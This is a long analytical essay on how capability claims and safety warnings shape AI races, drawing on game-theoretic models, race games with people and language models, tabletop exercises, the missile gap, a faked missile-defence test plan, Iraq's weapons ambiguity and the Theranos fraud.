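When a lab warns that its AI system is dangerous, rivals also learn that someone has built such a system. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found real, checkable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can reduce the danger, for instance by patching vulnerable software. But because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, a rival can infer that the lab's research is probably advanced, even though the warning doesn't disclose this, and may bring forward its next big investment.

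Suppose that 60% of labs with such evidence are advanced (*q* = 0.6). After a warning, the rival gains by speeding up only if it believes the chance that the sender is advanced is above 40% (*u* = 0.4). If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3 (*K*<sub>H</sub>) and a less advanced lab loses 1 (*K*<sub>L</sub>), because the advanced lab has a more valuable lead. Preparing a warning lowers a lab's payoff by between 0 and 8 (*C*), with every value equally likely. The benefit of warning, *b*, includes the lower risk of an accident and any outside reward.

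When *b* is 2.3, the only stable outcome with warnings is for the rival to speed up after half of them. If the rival never sped up after a warning, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would want to speed up. If it always sped up, an advanced lab would lose 3 to gain at most 2.3 by warning, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced lab, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

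An advanced lab then expects to lose 1.5 from the rival's reaction, so it warns only if preparation costs less than 0.8. The probability of that is 0.8/8, or 0.10. A less advanced lab expects to lose 0.5 and warns if preparation costs less than 1.8, which has a probability of 0.225. The rival's estimate of the chance that a lab that warns is advanced is

(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.225) = 0.4,

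exactly the level at which it does not mind whether it speeds up or not.

As *b* rises, the rival reacts to a larger share of warnings, until it reacts to all of them at a threshold that Ding calls *b*†:

*b*† = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*) = 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 4.6.

| Per 1,000 labs with evidence of danger | *b* = 2.3 | *b* = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
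| Warnings from the 600 advanced labs | 60 | 120 |
| Warnings from the 400 less advanced labs | 90 | 180 |
| Share of warnings from advanced labs | 40% | 40% |
| Times the rival speeds up | 75 | 300 |

Doubling the benefit doubles the number of warnings but quadruples the number of times the rival speeds up. Someone who checked only the published warnings would miss this, because all of them are true and the labs that publish them are no more advanced on average than before.

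Ding counts publicity among the outside rewards for warning, which matters for a lab whose warnings also impress investors. Without such rewards, a lab that would itself suffer in an accident warns only when the protection outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival, so voluntary warnings make an accident less likely. With rewards, this is no longer guaranteed. In Ding's own numerical example, which uses different values, a moderate reward improves safety by encouraging more warnings, but a large one causes so much racing that warnings make an accident more likely.

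A confidential channel to defenders can help. Suppose a lab in the example above, where *b* = 2.3, could also report privately for a slightly smaller benefit of 2.0. The rival would then speed up after only 10% of public warnings instead of 50%, and the share of advanced labs reporting their evidence, publicly or privately, would rise from 10% to 25%.

Ding's model covers only true warnings. A lab without evidence cannot send one, so the results do not apply to a lab that invents or inflates a danger. The model also assumes that the rival still has a chance of catching up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival instead.

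It is hard to tell from real cases how rivals react to a capability claim. Ding starts from Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its model Claude Mythos Preview, but acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Ding also gives clearer evidence of a lab reacting to news of progress. By OpenAI's own account, the company began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

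### Warnings that rivals do not believe

The rival Ding describes never doubts that the danger is real, but in an actual race it might suspect the lab of exaggerating to make competitors slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this suspicion. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because both fear losing their place in the race, they require so much evidence before acting that they fail to act together even when a warning is compelling.

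The paper also finds that selective disclosure can destroy trust in shared evidence. A rival that suspects a lab of showing only its most alarming test results will discount them, even if they are all accurate. So a lab that selects evidence to make a real danger look worse may persuade its rival less than if it had shown everything. The paper concludes that warnings are most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

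Believing a warning does not guarantee restraint either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone a larger one would be worse than they had thought. In its model, the loser of the race gets almost nothing, so the new belief barely changes the pressure to finish first, and under some conditions it speeds up the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result because it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival. Pausing becomes a country's best choice once the risk passes a level that depends on the gap in capability, though in some cases only if the country trusts the other to pause too. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which is how bad a government considers losing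 to a rival compared with a catastrophe. A warning can slow a government only if it fears catastrophe more than defeat.

### When a claimed lead invites an attack

A country that expects to lose permanently once a rival completes an AI system may attack before the system is finished. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this argument against a US race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of such a race generally assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the power to disable an opponent's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival that believed this would see the project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the system was complete. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps by hacking,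 might seem less dangerous than waiting.

They allow three exceptions: the rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself. A government that publicly claims an imminent, decisive lead undermines all three. Even a false claim can do this, because the rival acts on what it believes. The claimed timing may matter as much as the claimed capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which the estimated time until a weapons programme succeeds predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. Claiming that a breakthrough is months away may therefore be riskier than admitting to a long-term programme.

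Katzke and Futerman assume without argument that superintelligence would be decisive, but there are reasons to doubt it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and other analysts' view that espionage would soon erase any lead. An attack on a nuclear power could also bring nuclear retaliation, and a cautious government would want better evidence than a boast before risking that, especially since a weak rival could make the same boast. Rendall and colleagues answer that unjustified fears can still make states quick to strike in a crisis. Because AI capability is hard to verify, each side may also form its own view of who is ahead.

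The case for preventive attack is therefore strongest when the rival believes the claim, thinks it cannot catch up, and expects a limited attack to stay limited. The conditions for sabotage are less demanding, because a country can carry it out secretly and deny it. Some strategists propose keeping the peace by threatening to sabotage any country that races ahead. The threat works only if countries can tell how far their rivals have got, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* names in its title. If they cannot tell, an exaggerated claim could bring sabotage on a country that had not raced ahead.

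### Race games with people and language models

Domingos and Han studied race behaviour in people with a game that Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later repeated with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Two players act as AI companies. In each round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and pays more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the players split if they tie. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability that rises with the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

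In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each in the 10% version but only 27 in the 60% version. But a player who always chooses Safe earns only 5 against one who always chooses Unsafe, so fear of the other player can keep both in a dangerous race.

Domingos and Han found no clear difference in how often players chose Unsafe between the 60% and 90% versions, although a model of how strategies spread in a population had predicted rates of about 98% and 2%, respectively. In Pham and colleagues' analysis of 340 players, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time overall in the first five rounds. Exploratory analysis linked later Unsafe choices to the opponent's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. If companies behave like these players, a rival's latest visible move may matter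 more to them than the size of the danger. That comparison calls for caution because players in a short game risk only a small payoff and have no staff, investors or government to answer to.

Pham and colleagues compared seven language models, with 60 records of play for each, and found that they varied widely in how often they chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average, but its patterns of play differed from those of the human players.

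Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. In a separate test, changing the story around the game but not its rules shifted the rate of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. The detailed audit of comprehension covered only Qwen, so the newer models may understand the game better. Even so, a language model's choices in such a game are weak evidence of what a company or government would do.

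### Deception in tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises give players more freedom, including to deceive. In Intelligence Rising, teams represent governments and technology companies, typically two of each. They choose policies and allocate research effort, can keep their actions secret, and learn the results from a facilitator. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that the side losing the race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Companies stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally, and deception was common even after teams agreed to slow down.

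These findings only loosely support the worry about preventive attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not count how often each event happened, and facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also designed the game, wrote the paper, and decided during play whether a team's actions succeeded. Many players worked in AI or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Players with nothing real to lose may also find it easier to order an attack.

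None of these models or games has tested the central case of overclaiming, in which a lab or government claims a capability it does not have and a rival must decide whether to believe it. The labs in Ding's model cannot lie about danger, and the players in Domingos and Han's game could see each other's true progress. The early-warning model includes suspicion that evidence of danger is exaggerated, but not suspicion of boasts about strength. Teams in Intelligence Rising did deceive each other, but nobody varied the deception to measure its effect.

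Researchers could test this by changing the two-player race to hide each player's progress, let players announce any figure they like, and give some randomly chosen opponents a way to check the claims. Comparing how often players chose Unsafe would show whether false claims speed up a race and whether checking prevents it. Adding an option to sabotage a rival would test whether players respond to a claimed large lead by attacking or giving up.

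## What declassified records show about the missile gap and other bluffs

Governments sometimes claim or hint at weapons they do not have, and declassified records let historians check some of those claims. The best-documented case is the missile gap, the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief, but Americans made the forecasts that alarmed Washington.

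### From Sputnik to a forecast of 500 missiles

The scare began with real Soviet achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and by early November it had put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. That month a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither report. It warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it called for more missiles and a national programme of fallout shelters. Newspapers reported its main conclusions before the end of the year.

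In December 1957, a National Intelligence Estimate, which combines the judgements of US intelligence agencies, indicated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers. In a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), CIA official Howard Stoertz called the 1957 forecast the greatest overestimate of the period.

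On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history released in 2011, reports that two CIA analysts reviewed Soviet statements of this kind in June and accepted the claim as fact. One of them, Roland Inlow, had already accepted it in January, so the speech may have reinforced a belief that earlier boasts and the missile tests had created.

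Khrushchev's speech gave no number, so the analysts had to produce their own. They could monitor test flights, but they could not see inside factories and had not found any operational launch sites. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts advising the CIA's director noticed that the Soviet Union was testing more slowly than they had predicted. They had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July, but only 15 had taken place by the time they met. They concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. The next forecast, which the agencies approved in February 1960, was lower than the one from 1957 but still far too high. Its low end was based on one factory building missiles and its high end on two.

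The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The September 1961 figures come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate that ended the controversy, and the rest come from Parkinson and Potter.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Main forecast, Feb 1960 | Air Force, Feb 1960 | Main forecast, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Main forecast, Sept 1961 | Actual |
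|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 75–125 | 91 |

Other agencies also overestimated the Soviet missile force, although the Air Force usually gets the blame for the missile gap. The Air Force's February 1960 forecast for mid-1961, the period that most worried Washington, fell inside the range that the other agencies accepted, and even the low end of that range was 35 times the actual number. The Air Force's forecasts for 1962 and 1963 were the highest.

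All the agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 flew well in tests, but it was huge, needed enormous support facilities, and used a fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. US analysts concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

Inlow and his colleagues estimated from American experience that a force of the size they were forecasting would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but they could find no sign of either. They could explain the missing launch sites, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, but not the missing workers. According to Stoertz's CIA paper, they decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment.

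The intelligence agencies were also under pressure to put a number on Soviet ICBMs. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, admitted in an unpublished note of February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that for a less important weapon the agencies could have declined to give figures until they knew more, but with the ICBM they felt they had no choice.

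### Who gained from the gap

Khrushchev knew that his boast was false, if Oleg Penkovskiy told the truth. Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the United States and Britain, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when it was practically nonexistent. Satellite photographs soon supported his account. The bluff was effective because part of it was true. Foreign governments had seen that Soviet rockets worked but could not see how few the country had deployed.

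In Washington, the military services benefited from different estimates of Soviet missile strength. A high estimate strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, argued that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and would not stop at a force large enough to deter an attack. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA's director preferred 400, and the Army and Navy said 200. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

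The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they also had a stake in the estimates. They competed for money with the Air Force, which benefited from a high Soviet missile count, and the Navy was building its own missile submarines. A low count helped the Army and Navy, so their accuracy does not prove they were more honest.

The Air Force resisted scrutiny. In early 1960 it briefed other agencies on a long list of suspected launch sites without giving the evidence to the interagency committee responsible for missiles. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the evidence. A working group then assessed about 95 locations. It confirmed only the already known test range at Tyuratam and rated four others as possible.

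Air Force officers may have believed their own numbers. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the Air Force still dissented, putting Soviet strength at about 50 launchers. It argued that the SS-6 had been available early and had performed well, so the Soviet Union must have deployed it. An officer could have argued this to protect a budget or because he sincerely thought the cameras had missed some launchers.

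Politicians also had a stake in the argument. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could. Both may have been reasonable, since they were about different things. But Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat preparing to run for president, opened a hearing a week later by demanding to know why the Republican administration had changed its "yardstick".

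John F. Kennedy warned the Senate of a coming missile gap in 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The claim was badly inflated, but he had official grounds for it, since the forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 had barely changed by election day. As the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains, the gap compared the missiles the United States planned to have with those analysts expected the Soviet Union to have, not two existing forces. Kennedy presented one side of an ongoing dispute as settled, which is overclaiming but not necessarily lying.

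Eisenhower had good reason to doubt Khrushchev's missile claims, but he could not have been certain they were false. The U-2 had found no launch sites, but it had left large areas unphotographed, and Eisenhower's own intelligence director was still forecasting a large Soviet missile force. The CIA's records therefore do not support the stronger claim, often made in popular accounts, that Eisenhower knew the truth and could not reveal it. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, states for example that he knew from U-2 photographs that Khrushchev was lying.

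### How Corona ended the controversy

The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers. His route would have taken him over two suspected launch complexes, at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. In August, Corona, a new American satellite programme, returned its first usable film. Its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but each mission covered far more ground. A December mission photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two complexes from improved pictures.

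In October 1960 a new type of Soviet ICBM exploded at Tyuratam during preparations for its first test. The blast killed or injured hundreds of people, and the dead included the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio reported that he had died in an air crash. Over the following months, American analysts pieced together what had happened. The explosion and later test flights showed that the Soviet Union was already working on a successor to the SS-6, which made a large SS-6 force less likely.

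Analysts changed their minds gradually. In June 1961 they still could not tell whether they had found few sites because the Soviet Union had built few or because they had not looked in the right places. By September they judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The small number of sites they had found was now evidence that few existed, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Their forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125, also turned out to be right. The same agencies' earlier forecast for that date, made without photographs, had been wrong by a factor of four or five.

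The new evidence confirmed the agencies' count of 250 to 300 shorter-range launchers, most of them within reach of Western Europe, so not all of the estimates had been inflated. Khrushchev had a formidable missile force, but he had exaggerated how much of it could reach the United States.

In a memoir passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the time, wrote that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. The declassified text of the September National Intelligence Estimate gives a higher figure of 10 to 25 launchers. The low end allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire only "a token ICBM salvo from a few launchers", located at Tyuratam and perhaps Plesetsk, and the high end allowed for undiscovered sites.

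Analysts reached the figure of four afterwards. Stoertz wrote in his CIA paper that the September range was "somewhat high" and that the agencies lowered it again. Ellsberg was therefore right about Soviet strength but made the estimate sound more precise than it was. Analysts did not firmly identify Plesetsk as an SS-6 complex until 1962. Four launchers also did not necessarily mean four missiles, because analysts assumed in the estimate that crews could reload and fire again some hours later.

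The main finding about Soviet forces leaked within four days. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, told readers of *The Washington Post* that the estimated maximum had dropped from about 200 ICBMs to "well under 50". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also says that information about the real state of Soviet forces stayed secret for years, but this is true only of the photographs and the exact figures.

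### The American build-up and the missiles in Cuba

The United States was already developing the Atlas and Titan ICBMs and the submarine-launched Polaris before Sputnik. Fear of falling behind did not start these programmes, but it brought them more money and made them harder to oppose. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the American build-up as a reaction to Khrushchev's boasts, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that better intelligence could have delayed it, but the dates support a more limited claim.

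Fear of a missile gap probably brought the American missile build-up forward and helped to win support for it, but it cannot explain why the build-up continued after Washington knew there was no gap. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no missile gap. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to pay for faster production of Polaris and more capacity to build Minuteman, a new ICBM. The September estimate did not reverse this policy, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Gresham, in an article for the Warfare History Network, says McNamara wanted the American force to match the Soviet one. If so, the planned force should have shrunk when the forecast of the Soviet force fell by about three-quarters, but it did not.

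The Soviet Union then built many more missiles. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, US intelligence agencies in the 1960s failed to foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed US deployments. The agencies, which had predicted far too many Soviet missiles in the 1950s, later underestimated the buildup.

On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. Khrushchev learned from the speech that the administration knew he had been bluffing and was willing to say so. About seven months later he decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

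The missiles in Cuba would have given Khrushchev the capability he had pretended his ICBMs provided. The Soviet Union had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory. It had 38 ICBM launchers at home and planned to put about 40 launchers in Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers that could hit American targets.

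The speech did not necessarily cause the decision. Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had, and the imbalance would have troubled him even if Gilpatric had kept quiet. He also had other reasons to act, since the United States had backed an invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was stationing missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. In his memoirs, Khrushchev said he wanted both to protect Cuba and to even out the balance of power. The speech may have mattered because it removed his easiest way of hiding weakness, and a real deployment was one of the few substitutes. But Alsop's column had already made the same facts public, and historians cannot isolate the effect of one speech from everything else that happened between October and May.

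### A plan to fake a missile-defence hit

In the early 1980s the US Army flew four tests of the Homing Overlay Experiment, an interceptor meant to destroy an incoming nuclear warhead by colliding with it in space. Earlier American interceptors had carried nuclear explosives because they could not hit a target precisely. The Army prepared to fake success in the first two tests.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated a decade later. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), the Defense Department planned to make near misses look like hits to deceive the Soviet Union and influence arms-control talks. But the plan did not affect the outcome of the first two tests, and the department dropped it before the third. GAO's published findings include no sign that the plan changed what Soviet officials believed.

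The fourth test, on 10 June 1984, succeeded. Years later, *The New York Times* reported allegations that the Army had rigged it by putting a radio beacon on the target, to win funding from Congress. By then the government had spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, and some members of Congress worried that a fake test had helped to justify the spending.

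GAO rejected the allegation. The test data showed that the interceptor had steered itself into the target with its own infrared sensor, and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The target carried a beacon so that people on the ground could track it, but the interceptor had no receiver for the signal.

GAO also found that the Defense Department had never told Congress about the deception plan or that it had made the target easier for an infrared sensor to see. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable, because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and concluded that the Army and the department had not misrepresented the system's performance. That conclusion is fair if the claim is that the interceptor found and hit this target. The test was weaker evidence that the interceptor could find an enemy warhead, since an enemy would not make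 its warheads easier to see.

Both sides later told the story selectively. The programme's critics in the newspaper were wrong about the beacon. The Army's own account, *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (The Eagle, 2007), quotes the finding that nobody rigged the test and dismisses "naysayers", but it doesn't mention the deception plan or the enhanced target.

Ordinary overclaiming seems to have been more common than elaborate deception. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* examined seven missile-defence flight tests, five of which the programme's managers had called successes. It concluded that the managers had inaccurately described some results of four of the seven. In one case, the Army correctly reported that a cooling system for the sensor's window had worked, but wrongly claimed that the test had also proved that a protective shroud was effective.

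### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and by the 1991 Gulf War it also had biological weapons and an advanced nuclear programme. After that war, the United Nations required Iraq to disarm before it would lift economic sanctions. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, first tried to hide some of his weapons. When inspections proved more thorough than he had expected, he ordered his officials in July 1991 to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. They kept no records, so Iraq later struggled to prove that those weapons no longer existed. In 2003 a coalition led by the United States invaded, citing Iraq's supposed weapons as its main reason, and found no stockpiles.

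The Iraq Survey Group, the coalition's team of weapons investigators led by Charles Duelfer, offered an influential explanation. The Duelfer Report's *Regime Strategic Intent* concluded that Saddam had two incompatible aims. He needed to convince the UN he had disarmed so that it would lift the sanctions, but he also wanted Iran, which he saw as his main enemy, to think he might still have chemical weapons. He believed such weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and kept the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. The report says Saddam thought the UN's failure to reach a clear verdict "gave pause to Iran".

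The evidence that Saddam had a deliberate strategy of deception is weaker than the inspectors' reported conclusion suggests. An RFE/RL news report on Duelfer's testimony to the US Senate said that his inspectors had found "a strategy of deliberate ambiguity" aimed mainly at Iran. But the Duelfer Report cites a close associate of Saddam's who said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. The associate inferred the motive from Saddam's wish not to look weak and his private remark that the better part of war was deceiving. Many of the report's witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution, and the investigators warned that some had tried to hide their own role or shift blame.

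Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, disputes the idea that Iraq deliberately left doubt about whether it had weapons of mass destruction in order to deter Iran. He writes that researchers have had access to millions of pages of captured Iraqi records and have found no such plan. An Iraqi general had told American interviewers of a policy of "deterrence by doubt", but he later withdrew the suggestion and said that Western media reports had influenced him. For a decade Iraq's public position was that it had no such weapons. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told senior officials the same thing: "We have nothing; not even one screw."

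A recording made at the time is better evidence of what Saddam told his officials than a prisoner's recollection years later. The lack of a written plan is weaker evidence, because Saddam shared his thinking on weapons with very few people and often gave orders in person. The two accounts also conflict about what his generals believed. According to the Duelfer Report, Saddam hinted to them that he had "something in his hand", then surprised them in December 2002 by saying they would have to fight without such weapons. Helfont maintains that Saddam consistently told his subordinates the truth. Both could be partly right if Saddam was frank with some officials and boastful with others.

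Iraq's obstruction of inspectors has another explanation. In the early 1990s, Saddam had used the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected him from coups, to hide weapons, and inspectors later wanted to examine how it had done so. Helfont argues that Saddam refused because American intelligence had penetrated the inspection programme while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Analysts in Washington assumed he was still hiding weapons.

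*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes another trap. Admitting more of its past deception gave inspectors new reasons to distrust Iraq, but denying everything left the sanctions in place. After Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had turned biological agents into weapons and handed over a large collection of hidden documents. Inspectors concluded that Iraq had been deceiving them successfully, and they became more aggressive. The paper adds that Saddam had trouble getting subordinates to carry out his policy, so officials sent contradictory signals even when he wanted to cooperate.

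In late 2002, under threat of invasion, Saddam ordered full cooperation with UN inspectors. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before leaving in March 2003, and Iraq began to destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range. But Iraqi forces were also moving equipment to protect it from air strikes, the minister in charge of military industry had told his managers to hide illicit purchases of conventional weapons, and security officers were keeping Saddam away from the inspectors. To foreign intelligence services, Iraq seemed to be hiding forbidden weapons. At the UN in February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted messages in which Iraqi officials ordered a site cleaned before an inspection. Iraqi records later showed that the officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before.

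Iraq is the leading example in Baliga and Sjöström's theory of strategic ambiguity, but it may not fit the theory. Outside observers would find it very hard to tell a government that is bluffing from one that was caught lying and has since started to tell the truth.

It is also unclear how much Iraq's behaviour contributed to the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and terrorism. If that is right, clear proof that Iraq had disarmed might have prevented the invasion. The other holds that the administration mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. If this is right instead, the weapons were more a justification than a cause, and better proof might have made little difference.

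### What archives can show, and why AI is harder to count

Archives are most useful for establishing what a speaker knew. Outsiders in 1959 could not have shown that Khrushchev was lying, and members of Congress in 1984 did not know that the Army had prepared to fake a result. The most valuable records were made before anyone knew how events would turn out, because nobody could have shaped them to fit the outcome. Motive is harder to establish, since officials rarely write down that they are exaggerating to protect a budget. Archives also cannot show how many missiles the United States would have built if Khrushchev had said nothing, or whether Saddam would have stayed in power if his officials had kept records in 1991. Historians can only ask whether policy changed when the belief did, and in the case of the missile gap it changed less than one would expect.

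Corona could settle the missile gap because the dispute was about the number of launchers, which a camera could count. Agencies broadly agreed on what a launcher was. Launch complexes were large and stayed in one place, and they took well over a year to build, so a photograph remained informative for months.

AI capability differs on each of these points. No single number describes it, and a model's score depends partly on how well testers elicit its abilities. A developer can also change a system much faster than an army can build a launch site, so an accurate assessment may soon be out of date. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show how capable its models are.

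A released AI model is easier to check than the Soviet SS-6 missile was in 1960, because outsiders can test the model themselves. But when a claim concerns an unreleased model or a rival's military software, outsiders are closer to the position of Inlow and his colleagues before the Corona satellites. They may know that a technology works but not how far a rival has developed it, and their superiors may still want a numerical estimate.

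## What court records show about Theranos, staged demonstrations and false AI products

Courts can make a company hand over its emails and test results, and lawyers can question its staff under oath. Within a few years of a claim, court records can therefore show what the speaker knew, while historians of the missile gap had to wait decades. The fullest record of this kind concerns Theranos, which sold blood tests, not AI. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, had separate trials in 2021 and 2022 that lasted nearly four months each.

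### What Theranos's machine could do

Theranos told investors and patients that it could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen summarised the trial evidence in an appeals court opinion that opens the *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition. The company developed 300 tests for small samples, but only twelve ran on the Edison, the only device of its own that it used on patients. It ran other tests on third-party machines, some of which it had modified.

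Even on those twelve tests the Edison was unreliable. Employees testified that it consistently failed quality-control checks. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director, said Theranos ran its proficiency tests, which regulators require as a neutral check on a laboratory, on other firms' machines while testing patients on its own. An AI developer would do much the same if it reported benchmark scores from a better system than the one its customers get. When staff ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, the results differed so much that Pandori doubted the Edison's accuracy. Theranos later reviewed its data for 2014 and 2015 and found a "possible patient impact" for every test it had reported from an Edison.

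Investors and other important guests saw none of this. Staff put them in a room with an Edison or a newer prototype and led them to believe it was analysing their blood. The machine was running a dummy programme called a "null protocol", while employees secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' equipment. An accurate result was therefore not evidence that the device worked.

### What investors heard and did not check

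Much of the fraud concerned Theranos's business rather than its blood-testing technology. Brian Grossman, who invested in 2014, testified that Holmes and Balwani told him the company had earned $200 million from the Defense Department. Theranos's controller testified that the company had no revenue in 2012 or 2013. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Theranos claimed that it would bring in more than $100 million in 2014 but brought in a little over $100,000.

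Several investors also came to believe that the military was using the device on the battlefield and in medical helicopters. General James Mattis testified that this never happened. Prosecutors played a recording of a December 2013 call in which Holmes told investors that Theranos was "doing a lot of work for special operations command". That statement is vaguer than a claim of battlefield use, but it would have encouraged the belief.

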